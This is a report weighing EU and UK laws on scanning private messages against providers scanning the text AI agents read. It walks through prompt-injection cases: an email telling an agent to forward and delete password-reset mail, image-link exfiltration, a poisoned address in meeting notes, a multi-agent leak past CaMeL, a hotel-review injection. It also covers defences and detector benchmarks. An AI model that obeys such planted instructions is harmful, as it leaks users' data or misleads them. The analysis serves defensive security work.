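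### The British power

The UK has passed a law that could require scanning of private messages. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to issue a notice requiring a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse content in public or private communications. The power covers terrorist content only in public posts. Ofcom can also require a company to make its best efforts to develop or obtain suitable technology.

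The Act contains no exception for end-to-end encryption. Before Ofcom issues a notice, it must obtain a report from a skilled person and consider the notice necessary and proportionate. The technology must also meet minimum standards of accuracy that a government minister approves. While the bill was in Parliament, Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave the UK than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was technically feasible and the technology had met those standards.

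Both sides could treat the minister's statement as a victory because it did not change the text. Privacy campaigners took it as an admission that no suitable technology existed. The government replied that its position had not changed and that the power remained. The government's reading matters more to Abelson and colleagues' argument, because a power like this can stay in law, unused, until somebody accredits a scanner.

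### The European negotiations

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics soon named "Chat Control". It would have let authorities order a service to search for grooming and for known and new images of child abuse, including in encrypted messages. Parliament responded in November 2023 with a narrower version that protected encryption. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, couldn't agree on a position until November 2025, when it dropped the explicit duty to scan and settled on voluntary detection. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the objection that the text would make scanning a business expectation by rewarding services that volunteered and penalising those that didn't.

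Meanwhile, companies scan messages under a temporary exception to the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications. Parliament voted against extending the exception in March 2026. In July it approved a new version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, although according to the scientists' letter there was no majority in favour. The regulation lets providers scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, currently scan messages this way, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). *Chat Control 2*, by the Swedish campaigner Alexandersson (2026), notes that companies using the exception must publish their numbers of hits and their error rates from 1 February 2027, and that the Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028.

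The permanent law is still under negotiation. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reduces the main dispute to a choice between letting services scan all their users voluntarily and requiring them to scan suspects. The table gives the positions as of late November, mostly from a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises.

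| Question | Governments in the Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages? | Those of all users, if the provider chooses to scan | Those of specific users |
| Searching for what? | At least nine countries: known images, new images and grooming. Others want less | Known images only |
| Who approves? | The provider decides | A judge, in advance |
| Compulsory orders? | Divided | Yes, against specific people and with safeguards |
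| Encrypted messages? | Provisionally excluded, but see below | Protection is a condition for discussing detection |

The governments' reasons are partly practical. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching at scale across the EU, which a permanent law would fix. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish civil society groups had found on TikTok. But TikTok is largely public, and videos that outside groups could find there are weak evidence that private messages need to be searched.

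Child-protection groups want the law soon. On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, that children's safety online is at risk unless negotiators agree "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). In July, Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance had asked for permanent rules balanced with privacy (Murphy, 2026, *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*).

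The sixth round of talks between the three institutions, on 29 September, ended without agreement on private chats. In its note on that round, which Alexandersson summarises, the presidency acknowledges that it has no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders. Some governments oppose orders against particular users, and others oppose orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. A few might accept safeguards such as search plans and later review. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that by late November there was talk of bypassing Parliament's negotiators. The presidency denied contacting the leaders of Parliament's political groups.

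### Is encryption still excluded?

In June the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. France presented this as a concession to Parliament. The exclusion would also seem to rule out client-side scanning, which has little purpose where a service can read the messages on its servers.

A leaked Irish proposal, which the French outlet Contexte published on 1 December, has put that agreement in doubt. Reuter reports that, on the German bar association's reading, the rules on voluntary scanning would no longer explicitly protect end-to-end encrypted messages. The association warns that providers could then scan messages on users' devices before encryption. The scientists call the proposal ambiguous on the same point. Removing the protection would leave a company that wanted to scan with one less legal obstacle, though it would not itself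 authorise scanning.

Besides the wording on encryption, the bar association objects to mass surveillance without suspicion. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, says that making such surveillance voluntary for the provider doesn't make it compatible with the rule of law. The same criticism applies to AI companies that scan what agents read, because they also do so by choice. Von Raumer wants scanning limited to known material and named suspects, and allowed only with a concrete suspicion and a judge's order. He also wants lawyers' correspondence with their clients protected.

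The scientists' letter had 594 signatures from 34 countries on 1 December, and Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, counted more than 650 a day later. It is the fifth such letter since July 2023. The signatories compare scanning on the device to a camera in every living room that watches for domestic disputes and forwards the footage to the police. They expect the scanning to be extended to other purposes and fear that less democratic governments would use it to detect critical memes in real time. They support Parliament's position that scanning should cover only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, never a whole service or region.

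The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate for the presidency. Reuter, writing that afternoon, reported no outcome and thought it far from certain that the talks would finish on time. One option under discussion would keep voluntary scanning and add broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher, of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft, called this ridiculous, arguing that doing both is not a compromise if the question is whether to use mass surveillance or targeted measures. The next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary regulation will still allow providers to scan unencrypted messages until April 2028.

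## The case for limiting what the agent can do instead

People who favor limiting the agent's powers assume that some injections will get through despite any defense. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos compares this to a change in computer security about a decade ago, when companies stopped trying to keep out all malware, assumed that some would get in, and worked on containing it.

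The main reason to limit what the agent can do, rather than rely on scanning, is that an attacker can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that vendors advertise products that catch "95% of attacks", a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent twenty emails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

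### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an injection can steal data only if the agent has three things at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An agent that reads only public web pages has nothing secret to leak, and an agent that can't contact the outside world can't send an attacker what it finds.

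Users can assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect individually harmless tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also be enough. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read both the user's private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could publish proposed changes. Willison has collected dozens of examples of attacks that exploit this combination in commercial products. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

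The trifecta explains data theft, but an agent that can't send anything out can still delete files. Meta's Rule of Two therefore widens the third item, sending data out, to include any change outside the agent. In McKerchar's summary, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself.

### One malicious email

Suppose an agent can search and read a user's mail, but can send messages only to addresses the user has approved. The program around the model enforces this limit. An attacker sends the user an email instructing the agent to forward all password-reset emails to a certain address and then delete them.

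1. The user asks for a summary of today's mail. The program fetches the messages, including the attacker's, and adds them to the context.
2. The model falls for the injection. It searches for password-reset emails and finds several.
3. The model calls the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The program doesn't find that address on the list, so it refuses. It never judges the wording of the attacker's email, so the attacker gains nothing by rephrasing it.
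4. The model tries another route, and writes a summary containing an image whose web address has the stolen text inside it. If the mail app loaded the image, it would deliver the text to the attacker's server. The program has to check images and links against a list as well, as Willison (2023) recommends in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*.

The attacker fooled the agent but got no data. The user still isn't entirely safe, because the agent's summary may be false, and if the agent can delete mail, it may delete the password-reset emails. It could also persuade the user to leak the data. Willison imagines an assistant that asks the user to paste a block of scrambled text into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey.

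The list also has to be strict. If it included everyone who had ever written to the user, sending the email would put the attacker on it.

### Sandboxes, credentials and approvals

A sandbox confines the agent to certain files, programs and network addresses. Claude Code has one, which the operating system enforces, but McKerchar notes that users have to turn it on. Users also have to turn on sandboxing in OpenClaw, a popular agent that can run its tools inside containers, which are isolated environments on the same computer. Sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI's agents showed in the summer of 2026. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it is supposed to have. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email.

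Developers can also keep passwords and access keys away from the model. The model asks for an action, and a separate program adds the password to the request. Meta's Muse isolates credentials this way, according to Cryptography Engineering. McKerchar warns that if the agent writes the whole request, an injection can change the destination to the attacker's server, and the program will still add the password. A stricter version fixes the destination and format in advance, so the agent can only choose an operation, such as listing a firewall's rules, and fill in its parameters. The agent then can't leak the password, but it can still misuse the service, and someone has to define every operation beforehand.

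The program can ask the user to approve actions that remain risky. Anthropic's experiment with testers showed that frequent questions offer little protection. McKerchar would have the program approve safe, common actions automatically and ask only about rare and irreversible ones. The user would preferably answer with a fingerprint or passkey, so that a hijacked agent can't fake the answer. Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, which is more flexible but less certain than a fixed rule.

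### Separating the planner from the reader

In all these designs, the model that reads the attacker's text also decides what to do next. Willison's 2023 proposal, the dual-model pattern, splits the two jobs. A privileged model talks to the user and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, it works like this:

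1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the full text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

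An injection in the email can spoil the summary, but it reaches only a model that can't send or delete anything. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse.

It also had a flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found two years later. Willison (2025) describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to open the notes, extract the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan was correct.

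DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this hole by keeping track of where data came from:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that carries it out.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the quarantined model as needed.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Values derived from other values inherit their history, so an address extracted from the notes still counts as coming from the notes.
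4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. For email, the policy might allow only trusted recipients and ask the user about anyone else.

In the electricity bill example from the start of this report, the privileged model would write a program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and account number, and pays. An advertisement in the inbox couldn't add a second payment, because the model would have written the program before any email was opened. The account number would still come from an email, so the policy might allow the payment if the user had paid that account before, and otherwise require the user's approval.

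CaMeL could also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's device might be enough. The provider of the privileged model would then receive the user's request but no mail to scan.

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to look up job applicants in a database and another to send a colleague a summary. All three used CaMeL. The researchers put an injection in the database, and the coordinator copied the returned text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

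The researchers' fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. They had configured CaMeL without any policies on data, and one such policy, a fixed list of approved recipients, might have stopped the email.

### The cost in completed tasks

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much these designs hinder agents when nobody is attacking. They gave five models 57 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. They tested CaMeL and Progent, a looser design in which a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls and ordinary code enforces the list.

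| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

Both designs held up well against attacks that the researchers' software rewrote to get around them. The attacks' success rate varied by model, but was at most 1.8% against CaMeL and 7.7% against Progent.

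Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the model. With no defence, 52.4% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, and CaMeL reduced that to zero. Only 1.8% succeeded against an undefended Claude-Haiku-4.5. CaMeL reduced that to 0.5%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by about 30 percentage points, which few users would accept. However, a more persistent attacker might succeed more often against the undefended model, and CaMeL's protection depends much less on how the attacker words the injection than the model's own resistance does.

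Small models do especially badly with CaMeL because it needs a model that writes working programs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on fifteen openly available models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. One model failed in 68% of its attempts to produce a program that ran. The paper's own system, also called CapLite, uses fixed code to decide what the agent may do, and requires details such as the recipient and amount to appear in the user's request. It stopped all 13,935 attacks but completed only 28.1% of the tasks, so replacing the model-written program recovered little of the loss.

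Stronger models should narrow the gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the penalty for using their version of CaMeL shrank as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. The figures in the table come from cheaper models, so they probably overstate the penalty with the best models of late 2026.

Even with better models, limiting the agent will make it somewhat less useful, because in some tasks the untrusted text is supposed to determine the actions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list published on a web page. The planner has to read the list to plan the work, but reading it exposes the planner to hijacking.

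Ma and colleagues also tried sixty more open-ended tasks but did not test CaMeL on them. GPT-4o-mini completed 28 with no defense and only 4 with Progent. With ROPE, a system that checks whether sensitive details trace back to the user, it completed 26, and about 3% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost more with ROPE, dropping from 22 tasks to 15. These results suggest that a careful design can be both safe and useful, but Ma and several of the same colleagues invented ROPE, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

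These designs can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In that paper, 17 tasks cost $5.40 in model fees, or $11.57 with an extra consistency check.

McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream coding agent had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, and he gave Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Gemini CLI as examples. The products that limit their agents mostly rely on sandboxes, isolated credentials and approvals, which are easier to add to an existing agent.

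### A warning in the agent's instructions

A much simpler measure is to warn the agent. In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether ideas and instructions could spread between agents through ordinary messages. Some did, and a few led agents to take harmful actions, though some models were much more susceptible than others. The researchers then added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions. After that, almost nothing spread, even when they searched for messages that would overcome the warning.

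This weakens the argument that everyone must accept scanning to protect everyone else from worms. If a paragraph of text can make an agent nearly immune, its owner can add that paragraph without showing anyone their mail.

I wouldn't rely on the warning yet. The researchers call their test environments somewhat artificial, worked mostly with two models, and think that better search methods might produce more infectious messages. Unlike a list of approved addresses, which works even when the model has been manipulated, the warning works only if the model follows it. An attacker can also steal one person's money with an injection that doesn't spread.

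### The reply from supporters of scanning

Supporters of scanning reply that a useful agent needs broad access. Matthew Green compares a sandboxed agent to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, with visitors and packages arriving all day. Somebody has to inspect what comes in, and there is far too much for people to read, so other models must do it. Green has doubts about such models, but his argument explains why a sandbox alone is not enough. McKerchar, who favours limits, concedes that an agent can't do open-ended research if it may contact only a short list of websites, and that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too much.

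Some designers of restricted agents openly accept this loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven researchers whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), examines ten applications, from simple assistants to software engineering agents, and argues that each can remain useful within limits. This is more reassuring for a company building an agent for one job than for someone who wants a general assistant.

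Limits also require setup work from users that a scanner doesn't. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Providers could supply sensible defaults, but users would still have to specify details such as which of their correspondents is their accountant.

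The hardest objection to answer is that limits on actions don't protect the agent's answers. Suppose a user asks for a good hotel in Paris, and one hotel's reviews contain an instruction to recommend it above all others. The agent can follow that instruction without attempting a forbidden action. Xu and colleagues left 20 of their 949 test cases out of the attack success rate because the attacker wanted only to place a sentence in the final answer, which CapLite doesn't defend against. A false hotel recommendation does little harm, but the same trick could make the agent omit an important clause when it summarises a contract.

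A scanner might catch the instruction in the hotel's reviews, though it would be less likely to catch a review that was simply false. Catching such instructions is a good reason to add scanning to an agent with limited powers, but it doesn't settle who should run the scanner. A user who mainly wants protection from doctored answers could run one on their own device, and if it missed an injection, the limits would still stop the agent from sending their mail to a stranger.

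## How far the comparison with encrypted messaging holds

Apple planned to scan pictures on customers' own phones, and *Bugs in our Pockets* objected to that plan. A company that runs an agent usually scans text on its own servers, where it needs the text anyway to run the model. This is the most obvious difference between the two kinds of scanning, but not all the others favour the provider.

| | Scanning encrypted messages on the device | Provider scanning what a hosted agent reads |
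|---|---|---|
| Where does readable text already exist? | On the participants' devices | On the provider's servers too |
| Who wrote the text? | The user and the people they talk to | Often strangers, but also the user and people they know |
| Whose interest does the scan serve? | Mainly that of third parties, such as abused children | Mainly the user's |
| What does it look for? | A list of known images, or whatever a classifier judges to be abuse or grooming | Whatever a classifier judges to be an injection |
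| What follows a flag? | Often a report and a blocked account | Usually a warning to the agent, missing text or a stopped task |
| Can the user refuse? | Only by leaving the service, if it scans everyone | In some products; several providers mention no opt-out |
| Whose data besides the user's? | That of everyone in the conversation | That of anyone who wrote to the user or appears in their files |

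### The provider already has the text

If a hosted agent opens an email from a clinic to draft a reply, the email reaches the provider in readable form whether or not the provider scans it. With an encrypted message, the scan itself exposes the text to inspection. This difference is the strongest reason to think that the objections to client-side scanning don't apply to agents.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a third party to an encrypted message as anyone except its sender and intended recipient. If Alice asks a cloud assistant about this evening's weather, the company that runs the assistant isn't a third party to her question, because the assistant is the intended recipient.

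The argument covers only text that the agent reads. A scanner that checked the whole mailbox in advance, to have results ready, would also examine mail that the agent might never open.

Critics can reply that the scan still adds information, starting with a judgement about the content. As Knodel and colleagues explain, encrypted messaging promises that outsiders learn nothing about a message, not even its first letter or whether it contains a certain word. Even a yes or no about injections would break that promise. The provider of a hosted agent has made no such promise, and the verdict "no injection" reveals almost nothing about the clinic's patient.

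A stored record is more serious. If the scanner wrongly flags the clinic's email and the provider saves a copy for its security staff to check, the patient's test results end up in a queue that exists only because of the scan.

Other people can also ask the provider to make the scanner look for something besides prompt injection. This risk is easy to overstate, because the provider already has a model that can answer almost any question about the email. But that model answers when the user gives it a task, whereas the scanner runs automatically on every text, and somebody has already decided where its results go. Asking the provider to check for one more thing is a smaller request than asking it to build the whole system.

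One of the paper's rules, which would help keep a scan narrow, is that a provider that processes encrypted content should use it only to fulfil the user's own requests. Collecting aggregate statistics on queries, for example, would break this rule. If the same rule applied to all agents, a provider could check the clinic's email before the agent acts on it, since the user presumably wants the agent to act safely, but could not keep the email to train the next classifier, even though that might protect other customers. Monitoring everyone's traffic to make everyone safer therefore needs a justification beyond the fact that the provider already has the text.

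### Victims and suspects

An injection scanner looks for attacks on the user, whereas a scanner for abuse images looks for evidence against the people whose messages it scans. Users therefore have good reason to want an injection scanner to work, and the difference also explains why its flags lead to a milder response.

But providers also scan for misuse by their users. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, says providers rate all of their users' activity for "badness" and have people review the worst of it. Marlinspike now runs Confer, a private chatbot that competes with the companies he criticises. His complaint also doesn't apply directly to injection scanning, which doesn't score the user. But it shows why the user's interest is a weak safeguard, since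 a provider can run both kinds of scanner on the same text and the user can't see what the provider is checking for.

Marlinspike would rather monitor the models, and suggests that companies train narrow models to each spot one kind of bad behaviour in the general ones. Claude Code's action classifier is closer to this proposal than its probe is, because the classifier checks the agent's actions, though it also reads the user's messages.

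Scanners for AI agents have a harder target than Apple's planned scanner, which would have matched pictures against a list. Matthew Green points out in *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, January 2025) that finding known abuse images doesn't require AI, but detecting nearly everything else that European and British politicians have proposed does. His examples include new abuse images, grooming and hate speech, and one proposed British amendment covered pictures of immigrants crossing the Channel in small boats. Prompt injections belong with these harder targets, because attackers can word them in endless ways that no list could cover.

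Prompt injection is a less troubling target for scanning than hate speech, though. A text is an injection if it is meant to give orders to somebody else's agent, whatever its subject or the opinions it expresses. A classifier limited to this definition would never have to determine whether a political statement was lawful.

Scanners for illegal content and for prompt injections both have to examine innocent material. In *Policy threats to encryption*, a set of slides for an internet standards meeting, Knodel objects to the phrase "client-side scanning of illegal content" because such a scanner has to check all content to find the illegal part. A provider that says it scans "for attacks" similarly leaves out that it has to scan harmless content to find them.

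### Refusal and other people's messages

Knodel's slides also call client-side scanning "consentless". Users of agents have more choice, at least in principle, because nobody has to use an agent. But they have less choice if the agent comes with the phone. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted services stay off until the user turns them on. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was off by default when it launched in iOS 18.1, but by iOS 18.3 it was on by default.

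It makes more sense to ask for this consent before the agent starts reading than before the scan. A user who accepts the agent but declines the scan gives the provider the same text and gets less protection. The case for a separate choice about storage is stronger, since a user might want a warning about a suspicious email without wanting the provider to keep a copy.

The user also can't consent for other people. Green imagines a WhatsApp group in which one member turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages in readable form. The others may never find out. Knodel and colleagues note that the law mostly treats consent as one person's permission, which fits badly with a conversation that belongs to several people. In *AI SNITCHES*, the campaign group Fight for the Future says it wants any participant to be able to ban agents from a private conversation.

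The ban would work in a group chat, where the app could enforce it for everyone. It is harder to imagine for email, where senders have never been able to control what the recipient's software does with a message. In both settings, the people writing to the agent's user lose most of their privacy when the agent reads their messages. A later scan matters mainly if it leads to a record or report about them.

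### Objections to the agent itself

Green, Knodel and her colleagues, and Signal president Meredith Whittaker all worry mainly about the agent's access to private data. Scanning that data is only part of the problem.

Green's essay notes that encryption delivers a message securely but does not control what the recipient's device does next. He expects agents to seek access to nearly all of a person's data, and much of the processing to happen on remote servers because phones are too weak. He then asks whom the agent will work for. Once a capable agent can read someone's files, the police could ask it whether its owner has written hate speech or is cheating on their taxes. They might call this good for privacy, since no officer would look through the files and the police would hear only about people who were probably guilty.

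The argument about the drug-sniffing dog applies here too, except that an agent can search for anything. Green thinks running the model on the user's own device doesn't solve the problem, because the problem is who is allowed to query it. He hopes society will make the right political choice but isn't confident it will.

If Green is right, banning injection scanners would do little to protect people from surveillance, because the agent itself is far better suited to investigating someone's taxes than a classifier that produces one score per text. Opponents of scanning can fairly answer that two systems open to abuse are worse than one. But anyone who accepts the agent and rejects only the scanner has to explain why the less capable system is more dangerous.

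Whittaker makes the most direct claim, that agents undo encryption. In an interview with Bloomberg in June 2026, she responded to a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that its assistant Copilot could do a family's Christmas shopping by following the group chat. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said this would require access to her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and the ability to message her siblings on her behalf. She said it would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

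A backdoor normally lets someone in without the owner's agreement. The word fits the person who asks Copilot to do the shopping less well than it fits their siblings, because that person has agreed and the siblings, whose messages also go to Microsoft, have not.

CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports Whittaker's view that encryption remains mathematically sound but that agents in the operating system bypass it. She is also worried about attackers, and said in January 2026 that Signal's encryption stops mattering if someone can "hijack this context window", according to Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026). Prompt injection hijacks the context, so this part of her argument is a reason to want some defence against it. A provider's scanner might help with that, but the agent would still have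 the access she objects to.

### A hosted agent reading public web pages

When a hosted agent compares prices on several shops' public websites, a scan exposes nothing confidential in the pages, since anyone can already read them. The need for protection is high, because anyone can also publish a page with an injection in it.

The list of pages an agent reads can still be private, since it might show that the user is looking for a divorce lawyer. The provider can already see the list if its servers handle the pages, and it could scan each page without recording who asked for it. With that precaution, the comparison with encrypted messages barely applies.

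### A hosted agent reading encrypted messages

The Christmas shopping is a harder case. The user addressed the request to the provider, but the siblings addressed their messages to the family. By the definition Knodel and colleagues use, the provider is a third party to those messages. They conclude that processing such messages in readable form on a server is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Technical ways of hiding the text from the provider might change part of that conclusion.

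According to the paper, a user who pastes the chat into a chatbot makes a deliberate, individual choice, which may be rude but doesn't break the messaging company's promise. A built-in feature makes the same disclosure routine, and the company that made the promise may be the one encouraging it.

Removing the scan wouldn't fix this. The siblings' messages would still reach the provider, and the agent would have less protection if one of them contained an injection. It is more useful to refuse the agent access to the chat in the first place. In November 2026 Signal updated its iPhone and Android apps to block such access by default, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). The update responds to features from Apple and Google that can read an app's contents by analysing the screen. *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* (Cluley, 2026)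 acknowledges that such features are handy for adding an event to a calendar, but they are less welcome when the screen shows a private conversation.

A messaging company can also add an assistant to a chat but restrict what it reads. In early 2025, Meta's assistant in WhatsApp group chats could read only messages that mentioned it and direct replies to those messages, according to Knodel and colleagues. A provider scanning the assistant's context would then see only those few messages, which people had mostly meant for the assistant, and the rest of the chat would stay encrypted. The restriction would also make the assistant less useful, because it couldn't draw on the rest of the chat to work out, for example, what everyone wanted for Christmas.

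### An agent on the user's own machine

If the model runs on the user's laptop, no provider receives the context. To scan it, a company would have to collect a copy of everything the agent read, or install a scanner on the laptop that reported back. Here the comparison with client-side scanning holds almost completely, because the scan would give the company access it didn't have before.

The user can still run a classifier locally. Knodel and colleagues consider processing that stays entirely on the device fully compatible with encryption, so a local scanner that warned only the agent or its owner would meet their standard. It would not meet that standard if it also sent its verdicts to a company, because a verdict reveals something about the text.

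Many agents that seem local don't belong here. Claude Code, for example, runs commands on the user's computer but normally sends the context to a model on a server.

Other products process some requests on the device and send others to a server. When Knodel and colleagues examined Apple Intelligence in early 2025, software on the phone sent each request to a small model on the device, a larger one on Apple's servers or, with the user's permission, ChatGPT. Apple hadn't published the rules for choosing between them. Users got a prompt before a request went to ChatGPT, but the researchers couldn't establish whether users would know when a request went to Apple's servers. The owner of such a phone would need to know where each request was going to judge whether a provider's scan gave the company any data it didn't already have.

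## How often is harmless text flagged, and what does it cost?

Little is known about how often the providers' own scanners flag harmless text. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% covers the actions auto mode checks, not the text the agent reads. Better evidence comes from Liu, who tested fifteen downloadable classifiers and two general-purpose language models acting as judges.

### Testing on text known to be harmless

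Liu measured false alarms on text known to contain no attacks, so any flag was a false alarm. The text came from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which imitates customer service at a shop and an airline. Both sets include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls directly, without an AI model or any planted attacks, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

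Liu measured detection by planting attacks, running the same calls again and counting an output as injected if it had changed. The simpler method of searching outputs for the attack's wording had failed because AgentDojo breaks long lines in new places. The search missed every output containing one common attack and labelled those outputs harmless, so a detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to be raising false alarms.

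Liu also measured detection on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. The table shows seven of the detectors and both judges. The false-alarm columns use the default threshold of 0.5. For the last three columns, Liu chose each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that set.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | Injections caught: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
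|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
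| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard would have stopped well over half of the AgentDojo tasks even though nobody was attacking. The outputs it flagged contained no instructions. Liu gives "Password updated." as a typical example. If a scanner drops that message, the agent can't tell whether the password changed.

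The best detectors avoid false alarms on this scale. The smaller of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged none of the 1,872 harmless texts in the two sets, and it still caught about 61% of the injections in each. Horizon-Labs' detector also flagged no harmless texts on AgentDojo, but it was tested on only 339 there, so its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 1%.

Liu gave the judges an advantage by showing them the user's request along with each tool output and asking whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. They still did worse than the best dedicated detectors, and because they are far larger models, running them on every text takes more compute.

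### Why published scores are a poor guide

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. A company that chose its scanner by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard. Mozilla.ai, which compared nine open detectors in 2025, concluded from BIPIA's emails and tables that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

Liu traced the gap to PIGuard's published training data, which contained 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

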